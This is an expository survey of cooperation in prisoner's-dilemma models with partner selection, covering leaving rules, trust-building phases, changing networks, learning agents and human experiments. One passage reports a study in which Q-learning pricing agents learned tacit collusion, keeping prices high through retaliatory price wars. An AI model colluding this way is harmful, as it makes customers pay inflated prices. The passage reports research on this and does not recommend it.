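*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies learning agents under four rules for staying with a partner. *Out-for-tat* keeps a pair together only if both have cooperated, and *reverse out-for-tat* only if both have defected. *Always stay* and *always switch* apply whatever the moves. None of these rules determines whether an agent cooperates, so a full strategy also needs a rule for playing.

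In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, half always cooperate and follow out-for-tat. The other half always defect, and they also leave partners who defect, because they would earn more with a cooperator. Each round, a pair of cooperators has a 0.9 chance of staying together and a 0.1 chance of being separated by an outside event. Agents without a partner enter a pool and are paired at random before the next round.

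Let u be the number of cooperators in the pool when a round begins. All 500 defectors are there too, so a share p = u/(u + 500) of the pool cooperates. Of the u unattached cooperators, up find another cooperator, while 500 − u already have one. After the round, nine tenths of all these cooperators still have their partner. In a steady state, that number must equal the number who had a partner at the start:

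500 − u = 0.9 × (500 − u + up)

Substituting for p reduces this to u² = 25,000, so u is about 158 and p is about 24%. Each round then looks like this:

| | Playing with a cooperator | Playing with a defector | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500 cooperators** | 380 | 120 | (380 × 3 + 120 × 0)/500 = 2.28 |
| **500 defectors** | 120 | 380 | (120 × 5 + 380 × 1)/500 = 1.96 |

After the round, 120 cooperators leave defectors and 38 of the other 380 lose their partners by chance, so 158 cooperators return to the pool, the same number that left it.

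If agents changed partners at random every round, cooperators would have an average payoff of 1.5 and defectors 3. Under out-for-tat, cooperators earn more than defectors because cooperators who meet stay together and leave the pool. Most of the agents left in the pool are defectors, so a defector seeking a new partner meets another defector about three times out of four. *Assortment*, the difference between how often cooperators and defectors meet a cooperator, is 76% − 24%, or 52 percentage points, although no agent can recognise a cooperator in advance.

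The population's average score per agent falls from 2.25 to 2.12, because a mixed pair earns 5 points in total, while a cooperating pair and a defecting pair earn an average of 4 points per pair. Cooperation spreads only if agents then copy whoever earns more.

| Staying rule for all pairs | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-tat | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| Reverse out-for-tat | 2.28 | 1.96 |
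| Always stay | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Always switch | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Reverse out-for-tat does equally well here because it keeps defectors paired with one another, which leaves mostly cooperators in the pool. But it is an odd rule for an agent to choose, because the agent has to leave every partner that cooperates.

If instead nobody can leave and the cooperators play tit-for-tat, with every pair having the same 0.9 chance of surviving, cooperators average 1.95 and defectors 1.20. Both averages are lower than under out-for-tat, but the defectors' falls much more, so retaliation gives cooperators the larger lead.

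The cooperators' lead also depends on how long good partnerships last. When a partnership's chance of surviving is 0.99, few cooperators are in the pool of unattached players, and cooperators earn 2.73 on average while defectors earn 1.36. Below 0.84, chance separations leave so many cooperators unattached that defectors earn more.

An agent whose partner defects should leave only if it is likely to find a cooperator quickly. If 24% of unattached agents cooperate, it spends an average of about 3.2 rounds with defectors before finding a cooperator, and then earns 3 points a round for about ten rounds. Staying with the defector and retaliating earns 1 point a round. Leaving is better unless the search would take more than 20 rounds on average, which happens when fewer than one in 21 unattached agents cooperates. Two out-for-tat players also have to search after an accidental defection, because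 they part, whereas two win-stay lose-shift players soon resume cooperating.

### Mixtures of cooperators and defectors

The equal split was an arbitrary choice. Repeating the calculation for other populations gives:

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators in the pool | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 24% | 2.28 | 1.96 |
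| 70% | 36% | 2.54 | 2.43 |
| 90% | 59% | 2.80 | 3.35 |

Cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up between about 11% and 76% of the population. Below 11%, they spend too long among defectors. *Core-Periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (2011) describes the same difficulty on networks, where an agent facing a large search cost may settle for a few poor links. Above 76%, there are so many cooperators to exploit that a defector loses little when one leaves.

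If agents gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more, a population that starts with more than 11% cooperators settles at about 76%, and everyone earns about 2.6 on average. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) cites an earlier model in which defectors also coexist with agents that respond to defection by leaving. Out-for-tat can therefore spread cooperation through a population of defectors once enough agents use it, but it can't eliminate defection.

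### Hit and run

The last defector is hard to remove because it can also protect itself by leaving. In a population where everyone cooperates with strangers, an agent can defect, leave and do the same to a new partner, earning 5 points every round while the others earn at most 3. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) analyses this problem for agents that can end a partnership at will and know nothing of a new partner's past. It proves that no population in which everyone opens with cooperation is in equilibrium. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both open with cooperation, so a population using only one of them is not in equilibrium when agents can leave. A population in which every agent defects and then leaves is in equilibrium.

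One remedy is to make new partnerships unattractive. In a *trust-building phase*, two new partners both defect for n rounds but stay together, and then cooperate for as long as the pair lasts. Either leaves if the other departs from this pattern. An agent that defects when cooperation is due gains T − R in that round, but it has to go through the phase again with someone else. The phase deters it when

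T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The right-hand side is the loss from spending n rounds at P that would otherwise have brought R, reduced to allow for the chance that the old pair would have ended anyway. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, the averages are:

| Rounds of trust-building | Following the pattern | Defecting as soon as the partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
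| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

A phase of two rounds is long enough, but one round falls just short. A phase of any length can work only if δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is also the threshold for permanent retaliation to work when nobody can leave.

Populations may not settle on the shortest initial phase of defection that sustains cooperation. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) calls this phase a "hazing period" and studies pairs that restart their sequence whenever their moves differ. Longer hazing periods give everyone lower payoffs, but more starting populations converge to them. A plausible reason is that when two agents disagree about when to start cooperating, the one that waits longer exploits the other.

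Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also found a way for some agents to skip the initial phase of defection. A share of the population cooperates from the first round, while the rest defect once and then cooperate. Partners of the same type stay together. In a mixed pair, the late starter exploits the early cooperator and the partnership ends. An early cooperator paired with another therefore has a reason not to cheat, since its next partner may be a late starter. In their numerical example, a mixture with about 88% early cooperators is stable and yields higher payoffs than a population of late starters alone. The agents differ only in strategy, so the mixture doesn't require inborn differences in trustworthiness.

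Charging for new partnerships can have a similar effect. Labour economists have long argued that unemployment works this way, because the prospect of a spell of low income makes workers reluctant to lose a job by shirking. Suppose everyone cooperates at once, but an agent pays a fee F each time it starts with a new partner. A hit-and-run defector, which changes partner every round, averages 5 − F. A cooperator pays only when chance ends a partnership, so with δ = 0.9 it averages 3 − 0.1F. The cooperator does better if F is above 2.22, and at that level it earns 2.78, more than under two rounds of trust-building. The fee has to apply to starting a new partnership, because if only the agent that ends a partnership pays, a defector can avoid the fee by waiting for its victim to leave.

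Reputation directly reduces defectors' anonymity. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, an agent that has reached the cooperative phase can give its partner a letter. Nobody can verify the letter's contents, but its existence alone shortens the trust-building phase. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated agents with public scores that reflect whether they have helped others. When recipients were assigned at random, cooperation rose and fell in cycles, partly because agents that refused to help defectors damaged their own scores. When agents chose whom to help, they could avoid defectors without that penalty, and cooperation almost reached its maximum.

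Small populations offer some protection against defectors even without scores. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues point out in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* that a defector can move from partner to partner in a large population but risks isolation in a small one. Hit-and-run defection therefore works better in a pool of thousands of interchangeable software agents than in a group of ten.

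### When agents can both retaliate and leave

These results don't make clear whether the option to leave helps cooperation overall, since both victims and cheats can use it. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) tested this by simulating evolution in a population of 100 with and without the option. The agents were small programs that could combine cooperation, defection and leaving in almost any pattern. The programs mutated over time, and those with higher payoffs produced more copies. Agents had no information about new partners.

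Cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it at every combination of benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and continuation probability (δ). It was 42% higher on average over b/c from 1 to 6 and δ from 0.01 to 0.95, though Graser and colleagues acknowledge that this figure depends on the ranges chosen.

To find out why, they compared two strategies that both defect in the first round and cooperate from the second. If a partner defects after that, one strategy retaliates by defecting forever and the other leaves. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, agents using either strategy average 1.6 a round among themselves. A lone agent that always defects averages 0.48 among retaliators, because it gets b only once from each partner before the pair separates. Among agents that leave, it averages 1.33 because it exploits new partners sooner. Retaliation therefore punishes defectors more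 harshly than leaving does while defectors are rare.

The comparison reverses once defectors are common. Leavers stay with one another, so defectors increasingly meet other defectors in the pool and earn less. When leavers, retaliators and always-defectors compete in one population, leavers earn more than retaliators unless always-defectors are very common. Graser and colleagues prove that whenever retaliators earn more than leavers, both cooperative strategies earn less than always-defectors.

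Leaving also slows the usual decay of cooperation. In a population where everyone cooperates, punishment goes unused, so agents that have lost the ability to punish earn as much as the rest and can spread by chance. Defectors then exploit them. If the defectors arrive while some punishers remain, the punishers that leave end up in partnerships with their own kind, while agents that tolerate defection stay with the defectors. Selection therefore removes more of the tolerant agents than it would if the punishers stayed and retaliated.

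Cooperation also recovers faster when agents can leave. In a population of permanent defectors, an agent that defects and leaves earns the same as everyone else, so its strategy can spread by chance. Once most agents leave after every round, staying distinguishes an agent from the rest. A strategy that defects once, stays, and cooperates if its partner also stayed can then invade. Recovery this way is possible at any δ, whereas recovery through reciprocity alone requires a high enough δ.

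The simulations did not include mistakes, which harm out-for-tat. Each agent also had only one partner at a time, drawn from a pool with no network, so a cheat who lost a partner could always find another.

### How fast links must change

On a *changing network*, an agent has several partners at once and can replace one while keeping the others. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts simulated such a network in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. They started with 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators, each with the same number of links. Each agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected on all of them.

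Strategy events and link events occurred in random order. In a strategy event, an agent updated its strategy by pairwise comparison, using total payoffs. In a link event, an agent linked to a defector tried to redirect the link to one of the defector's other neighbours, a sensible choice because defectors also seek out cooperators. Two cooperators kept their link. A cooperator and a defector disagreed about whether to keep theirs, and the one with the higher payoff was more likely to get its way. Two defectors both wanted to move their link, and their payoffs influenced which of them kept its end.

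W, the ratio of link events to strategy events, determined the outcome. With 30 links per agent and b/c = 2, cooperators died out when W was small and took over when it rose above about 4. On a fixed network, b/c would have to exceed 30 under the rule that it must be greater than the number of links per agent. The difference is even larger than this suggests, because pairwise comparison never favours unconditional cooperators when everyone has the same number of fixed links.

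The critical W was higher when agents had more links, because there were more unwanted links to replace. It was lower when payoffs had less influence on outcomes. In the main simulations that influence was slight. A cooperator with 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours earns nothing, while a defector in the same position earns 30 points, but the cooperator has a 46% chance of winning a dispute over their link. If higher earners nearly always won these disputes, cooperators would need more attempts to leave a defector.

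Changing links also altered the shape of the network. Near the critical W, the few surviving cooperators became hubs because everyone else was trying to link to them. When W was well above this value, cooperators were common and shared the links more evenly. In this model, cooperation therefore helped create hubs, whereas Santos and Pacheco's earlier work on fixed networks had treated hubs as a cause of cooperation.

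The modeller does not have to set W. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008), agents differ in how readily they cut a bad link, and competition between cooperators and defectors becomes an arms race to cut bad links faster.

### Links that adjust at once

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) studies the limit in which links adjust much faster than agents change their behaviour. Each agent cooperates with probability x, and links vary in strength instead of being present or absent. A link's strength moves towards the average of its two agents' values of x, so quickly that it can be treated as equal to that average. Two full cooperators therefore have a link of strength 1, a full cooperator and a full defector have one of strength ½, and two full defectors have none. Agents shift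 their own x towards that of their neighbours, giving more weight to strong links and to higher earners. The model is *mean-field*, meaning that it follows the distribution of x in a very large population instead of tracking each agent.

Without random variation, all agents in a population end at the same x. On a fixed network that links everyone equally, b does not affect this final value, because everyone receives the same help. In the calculations, the final value was never lower with links that change quickly than on the fixed network, and it became much higher once b passed about 3c.

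That threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose everyone cooperates with probability L and one agent raises its own probability by a small amount h. Each of its links strengthens by h/2, which is worth (b − c)L × h/2. It also cooperates more over links of strength L, which costs cLh. The net gain from each partner is

hL(b − 3c)/2

so slightly more cooperation pays only when b > 3c. The result depends on adding payoffs up. If agents compared earnings per interaction, stronger links would bring no advantage in a population of identical agents, and the extra cooperation would only cost them. The advantage of hubs on fixed networks disappears under the same change.

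There must also be enough cooperators at the start. For a population split between full cooperators and full defectors, Russell, Nugent and Bara prove that average cooperation cannot fall if b ≥ 3c and the cooperators' share is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). For b = 5c, that range is 25% to 75%. Within the range, final cooperation approaches 100% as payoffs influence copying more strongly. Some of the rise does not depend on payoffs. When payoffs have no influence and half the agents start as cooperators, average cooperation still rises to 61%, because cooperators have stronger links and so more influence on what others copy.

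The threshold of 3c is specific to this model and doesn't apply to all fast networks. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts got full cooperation at b = 2c with links that changed only a few times as often as strategies. Their agents could move a link from a defector to another agent, whereas in this model links only weaken, and agents can't replace a bad partner with a better one.

Random variation in x made a large difference in the simulations. Agents first converged on similar levels and then drifted together towards cooperation, reaching levels that none of their neighbours had shown. On the fixed network, the same variation led to defection. Russell, Nugent and Bara also prove that a steady distribution exists, but their proof requires the noise to have a variance above 4, and one of the simulations that reached cooperation used a variance of 0.01. The evidence for cooperation under mild noise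 therefore comes only from simulations.

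## Simulated learning agents

In most of the theory so far, agents start with a strategy, and successful strategies spread by copying. Learning agents start without a strategy and learn only from their payoffs. Simulations show which behaviour is rewarded strongly enough, under a given set of payoffs and options, for selfish agents to learn it. They are a poor guide to what a trained language model will do in the same game, because the model already has habits from human writing and later training, and its parameters usually don't change during play.

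### How trial-and-error learning works

In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a number, called a Q-value, for every move in every situation it can distinguish. The Q-value estimates the total payoff that will follow from making that move. In each round, the agent:

1. looks up its situation, for example "my partner has just defected";
2. usually makes the move with the highest Q-value, but sometimes tries another, which is called *exploration*;
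3. adds the payoff it receives to the best Q-value available in the situation it has now reached, often reduced a little because future payoffs count for less;
4. moves the old Q-value a small part of the way towards that sum.

The size of the last step is called the *learning rate*. If the rate is 0.05 and a move with a Q-value of 2 earns 5 points in a game with no future rewards, its new Q-value is 2.15.

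Suppose a Q-learning agent repeatedly plays a single-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its partners cooperate with probability p. The Q-value of cooperating settles near 3p, and the Q-value of defecting settles near 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The value of defecting is higher by 1 + p, whatever p is. If the partners are learning too, p falls and both Q-values fall with it, but defecting keeps the higher value, so everyone ends up defecting and earning 1 point a round.

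A *policy-gradient* agent has no table of Q-values. It stores its probability of cooperating, x, and after playing it raises the probability of moves that high payoffs followed. In the version that Russell and colleagues analyse, the average change in x is proportional to

x²(1 − x)² × (average payoff after cooperating − average payoff after defecting)

In a single-round game with a benefit b and a cost c, the difference in brackets is −c, so x falls towards zero. The factor in front is tiny when x is close to 0 or 1, so an agent that nearly always makes the same move learns very slowly.

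Both methods lead to defection here because the agent's move doesn't affect anything that happens later. Even when a move does affect later payoffs, a learner has to play long enough to discover that it does.

### Learning with a fixed partner

A partner that remembers can provide this connection. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), Q-learning agents played repeatedly against tit-for-tat, and all learned to play optimally against it. They had much more trouble against another learner. An agent gains from cooperating only if its partner already rewards cooperation, and neither learner starts out doing so. Each must also learn about a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. The agents that did best used longer histories, stored their Q-values in simple tables and explored for longer.

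Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that two Q-learning agents can learn to cooperate without communicating. The agents set prices for competing products, choosing from 15 possible prices after seeing what both had charged in the previous period. A firm that undercuts its rival takes customers from it, but both firms earn less if both charge low prices, so a high price corresponds to cooperation and undercutting to defection. The agents consistently learned to charge more than competing firms would.

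The agents may have kept prices high because they had learned something like reciprocity, or only because they had not discovered that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues tested this with an *impulse-response test*. Once both agents' behaviour had settled, they forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period, then let both return to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and so did the agent that had undercut it. Prices then climbed back to their earlier level over several periods. This price war usually cost the undercutting agent more than it had gained.

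One objection is that the learning takes too long. The agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, so firms that changed prices once a day would need centuries. They could train their agents in a simulated market first, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one.

Another objection is that the price war may be an artefact of training. Two agents with 15 prices each face 225 possible situations, and they have almost stopped exploring by the end of training. The forced price cut may put them in a situation they have not met for a long time, where their Q-values date from an early stage of learning. Their low prices would then reflect outdated Q-values rather than a learned deterrent. Calvano and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the agents' extra profits shrank when the agents gave less weight to the future, as expected if the threat of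 a price war was holding prices up. Another useful test would be to force an agent to *raise* its price. If its rival also responded to that with a price war, the response could hardly be a punishment for undercutting. Customers pay high prices under either explanation, but only a real deterrent would work against a new rival that looked for profitable ways to undercut.

Selfish learners may do better in brief encounters within a population than in long-lasting pairs. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin compared the two settings using gradient methods in repeated games. Selfish learning in stable pairs typically fails to reach the best outcome for the two agents. Brief encounters can reverse this, and large populations with flexible partner choice can reach the best payoffs.

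### Choosing partners by their last move

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) studies Q-learning agents that choose whom to play with. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one partner for a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The chosen agent could not refuse, and a popular agent could play many times in one round. Each agent had two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing, and both learned only from payoffs in the dilemma. The playing network's only input was the current opponent's last move, so an agent could learn just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its reverse.

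Over 14 runs, the population went through four phases:

| Training episodes, roughly | What the agents learned | Most noticeable change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2,500 | To defect, while still choosing partners badly | Mutual defection rises |
| 2,500–5,000 | To pick partners that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them | Exploitation rises |
| 5,000–15,000 | To defect against partners that had just defected and cooperate with the rest | Exploitation falls and mutual cooperation overtakes it |
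| After 15,000 | Mostly tit-for-tat | Mutual cooperation is stable |

In a control condition with random partners, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

Cooperation depends on the second phase, although it looks like a setback. Agents that have learned to seek out cooperators give them more games, even if most of these visitors defect. The extra games are worth little at first, because a cooperator gets nothing from a visitor that defects, but once some visitors cooperate, each of them brings it 3 points. The payoff of 0 for being exploited probably made this easier. In the b-and-c game, a cooperator loses c every time a partner exploits it, so frequent exploitation would have left popular cooperators worse off than agents nobody chose.

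The learned "tit-for-tat" also differs from the strategy in Axelrod's tournaments. An agent responds to its opponent's last move, which was usually made against a different agent, so an agent's public reputation consists only of its last move. When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector by defecting, others see only the defection and are less likely to choose that agent in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and benefited when others punished defectors. They earned the most during the third phase, even though most agents were turning to tit-for-tat.

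When agents explored more, the population moved through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative, partly because random defections hurt cooperators. Agents that explored too little did not reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes.

### Learning when to leave

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let Q-learning agents leave a partner but not choose a new one from the population. When either partner left, each was randomly matched with another unattached agent. Twenty agents played 20 rounds per episode with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each had to learn when to cooperate and when to leave.

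The agents learned to defect within about 500 episodes. Over the next few thousand, they began to learn that staying with a partner earned them more points, especially if the partner cooperated. Cooperation eventually prevailed, with many agents playing tit-for-tat and following a version of out-for-tat that considers only the partner's move. Some agents stayed with defectors even though they lost points by doing so. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave nearly the same results. When agents were given new random partners instead of choosing whether to leave, defection took over.

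These agents still knew a new partner's last move, so an agent that defected and then switched partners could not hide the defection. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed that information in *Defection at First Sight*. Their 20 agents knew nothing about a new partner in the first round and could learn to treat strangers differently from partners they had already met. Across 20 simulations, most agents came to defect in the first round, stay with the partner whatever it had done, and cooperate from the second round on. In later rounds they mostly played tit-for-tat or always cooperated, and mostly left partners that defected.

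This is the trust-building phase that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derived, and here the agents learned it on their own. Staying after the first round makes sense because a replacement would also defect in its first round. If agents applied out-for-tat from the start, two strangers that both defected would part before cooperation could begin.

The trust-building calculation showed that, at these payoffs, a single opening round of defection is at best barely enough to deter cheats. In the model where pairs restart whenever their moves differ, Russell and colleagues prove that permanent defection is the only equilibrium at the same payoffs if agents can plan just two different rounds and hardly discount the future. Unlike the agents in that model, the learners could stay and retaliate after a defection instead of leaving. Some agents in the final population did stay, and this may be what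 made exploitation unprofitable.

Cooperation took far longer to settle in this experiment, about a million episodes. Without any information about strangers, an agent has to learn from long partnerships that cooperation is beneficial, and it can't have many long partnerships until other agents have learned to stay with their partners.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes partner selection as a robust way for artificial populations to reach cooperation. Later results support this, but they are not very independent of one another. Leung and Turrini took part in most of the follow-up work, which tends to use small populations and closely related algorithms. The agents also choose from a very short list of strategies, so the experiments show that learners prefer tit-for-tat and out-for-tat to a few alternatives, but do not show that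 learners would find these strategies in a larger space.

### When leaving rewards cooperation

To find out why leaving helps, Russell and colleagues removed reciprocity altogether. Their policy-gradient agents have no memory. Each cooperates with a fixed probability x during an episode, and the modeller imposes one of the four staying rules on every pair. The payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
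|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | b | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | b + c | c |

This is the usual b-and-c game with c added to every payoff, which does not change how the moves compare. In each episode, one agent plays a fixed number of rounds, H, with partners from the population, and then only that agent updates its x.

Take an episode of two rounds, and suppose that half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A random partner therefore cooperates 50% of the time. The agent's move in the first round may affect which partner it has in the second:

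| Staying rule | Chance that the next partner cooperates, if the agent cooperated | The same chance, if it defected | What the agents learn on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-for-tat | 66% | 50% | To cooperate more, if b is large enough |
| Reverse out-for-tat | 50% | 34% | To cooperate more, if b is large enough |
| Always stay | 50% | 50% | To defect |
| Always switch | 50% | 50% | To defect |

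Under out-for-tat, a cooperating agent keeps its partner only if the partner also cooperated, and such a partner probably belongs to the cooperative half. A defecting agent always gets a random replacement. Reverse out-for-tat punishes defection by keeping two defecting agents together, so a defecting agent that keeps its partner probably has one from the uncooperative half. The difference between cooperating and defecting is 16 percentage points under both rules.

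The "always stay" rule, which keeps agents with the same partner, doesn't support cooperation when partners don't remember earlier rounds. An agent can defect in every round without changing what its partner does. The rule could support cooperation with tit-for-tat partners, which copy the agent's previous move.

The 16 points are the *variance* of x, a measure of how much agents differ in their tendency to cooperate. Cooperating in the first round costs c and gains b × variance in the second. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and gains nothing, because the episode is over. The agents therefore learn to cooperate more when

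b × variance > 2c

In the example, b has to be more than 12.5 times c. If all agents have the same x, the variance is zero and no benefit is large enough, because no partner is better than its replacement. The variance cannot exceed ¼, so with two rounds b must be more than 8c. (Russell and colleagues state the weaker requirement that b exceed 4c.) Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet, since a good partner is then worth more. By their general lower bound, b is large enough if b × variance exceeds cH/(H − 1), which for ten rounds is 1.11c. In the example, any b above about 7c would then be enough.

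The same condition helps explain the limits of out-for-tat in populations where agents copy others. If a share p of agents always cooperates and the rest always defect, the variance in cooperation is p(1 − p), which is small when either type is rare. Out-for-tat gave cooperators the advantage only when neither type was rare and agents could therefore gain by sorting good partners from bad.

As all the agents move towards full cooperation, they become more alike and the variance shrinks. Learning stops when b × variance falls to 2c, so on average the population settles short of full cooperation. Under always stay and under always switch, the population moves to full defection from any starting mixture.

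These results describe average learning, but an agent's actual updates depend on which partners and moves it draws. Russell and colleagues added this randomness and checked their equations against 30 simulations of 1,000 agents. Under the always-stay and always-switch rules, defection took over again. Under the other two rules, the population split into two clusters, one that nearly always cooperated and one that nearly always defected.

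The split happened even though the average incentive at first favoured defection. With b = 3, c = 0.1 and a starting variance of 0.05, b × variance is 0.15, less than the 0.2 that cooperation requires. Chance differences in what agents learned presumably raised the variance enough to meet this requirement. Another simulation supports this explanation. When every agent started at x = 0.5, a cooperative cluster appeared if the learning rate was high enough, because larger updates made agents differ more quickly.

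It is still partly unclear how stable the cooperative cluster is. Russell and colleagues prove that cooperation rises at first if the variance is large enough and the learning rate low enough, and that at least one long-run distribution exists. They don't prove that this distribution is cooperative, and the outcome can depend on where the population starts. The simulated dilemma was also mild, since b was 30 times c and defecting on a cooperator earned 3.1 points instead of 3.

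### Learners on networks

Cooperation is harder to learn on a network because an agent has several partners at once. In a pair, an agent that tries cooperating with a defector loses c and can then leave. If it has four defecting neighbours and plays the same move to all of them, it loses 4c each round until it replaces them. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) notes that cooperators surrounded by defectors fare worse on networks than in two-player games, and that mass defection quickly takes over. Learners on a fixed network also lack the protection that clusters of cooperators get when agents copy their neighbours.

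Earlier work on changing networks usually gave agents a rule for changing links. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini asked which rule agents would learn if they were free to choose. They concluded that loyalty prevents full cooperation. An agent that keeps a link to a defector gives the defector someone to exploit. Staying with a defector could help in *Defection at First Sight*, where pairs had to get through an opening round of defection before they could cooperate. Whether loyalty helps therefore depends on whether a partner's defection is a temporary test of commitment or its normal behaviour.

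Fan and colleagues let agents learn their moves and their links together, and report full cooperation. A simple calculation shows how learned links can change the incentives. Suppose an agent's neighbours all cooperate and drop anyone that defects on them, and a lost link stays empty for w rounds before a new cooperator fills it. On each link, a defector earns b once and then nothing for w rounds, an average of b/(1 + w), while a cooperator earns b − c in every round. Cooperation pays more if

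w > c/(b − c)

At b = 3c, an average wait of more than half a round is enough. This condition does not depend on the number of links, whereas on a fixed network the required b/c rises with the number of links. But the condition applies only once an agent's neighbours cooperate and have learned to drop defectors. Learners that start by defecting must first learn to do both, and until they do, each additional link to a defector lowers an agent's payoff from trying cooperation.

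## Experiments with people and with machines among them

Unlike copying agents and simulated learners, many people cooperate with strangers from the start and respond to how others treat them, without needing thousands of rounds to learn to do so. Researchers often compare the behavior of language models with these human results. Several teams have also put machines into human groups to see whether a few machines can change how the people behave.

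### People on fixed networks

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) tested the rule that cooperation lasts on a fixed network when b/c exceeds k. Each player had a place on a ring and either did nothing or gave up 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour b points. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike. After each round, they saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

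In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each student had two neighbours on a ring, and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. In seven sessions everyone kept the same place on the ring, and in the other six the computer reshuffled the places before every round. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed ring and declined on the reshuffled one.

In the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. They tested all nine combinations of b/c and k at values of 2, 4 and 6. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c was above k, and kept falling otherwise. Cooperators formed lasting clusters only when b/c was above k, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling again made cooperation decline, even with b/c above k.

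The rule b/c > k is exact only for very large networks, but the result still holds after correcting for size. For 24 players, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives b/c thresholds of 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours. All three combinations with b/c above k also exceed these higher thresholds, though b/c = 6 with four neighbours does so only narrowly.

Two years earlier, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) had reported no benefit from fixed networks in much larger groups. In the experiment, 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish schools played at the same time, 625 on a square grid with four neighbours each and 604 on an unequal network with two to 16 neighbours each. Cooperation on both networks began at about 60%, then fell quickly to about 40% and slowly to about 30%. When the same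 pupils then played with neighbours who changed every round, cooperation was low from the start.

| | Ring, laboratory | Ring, online | Grid | Unequal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Players** | 109 in 13 sessions | 1,163 in 48 sessions | 625 in one session | 604 in one session |
| **Neighbours** | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 | 4 | 3.13 on average |
| **b/c or its equivalent** | 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
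| **Rounds with fixed neighbours** | 50 | 15 | 51 | 51 |
| **Cooperation** | Stable | Stable only if b/c > k | Fell to about 30% | Fell to about 30% |

The payoffs do not explain the difference, at least according to the rule. The pupils' payoffs were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, which no choice of b and c can produce. For such games, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with a more general ratio, which can be written as

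(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

The pupils' game gives a ratio of 17/3, or 5.67, which is more than the average number of neighbours on either network. Payoffs do explain many other failures. In six earlier experiments that Rand and colleagues reviewed, the ratio ranged from 2 to 5.67 but never exceeded the number of neighbours. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2.33, so under the rule, cooperation should last only if players have two neighbours each.

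The size of the population is an unlikely explanation too, because the theoretical threshold is easier to meet in a larger one. A bigger concern is that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations however many pupils took part. The pupils also all played with fixed neighbours first and changing neighbours second, so the low cooperation in the second part may partly reflect what they had learned in the first.

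Rand and colleagues suggest that the pupils may also have experimented more than older players. Experimenting harms cooperation on a network because a single unprovoked defection can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k. At that rate, b/c must in theory be above 4.99 to sustain cooperation among players with four neighbours. If the pupils on the grid made unprovoked defections more often, the threshold could have risen above the b/c of 5.67 in their game.

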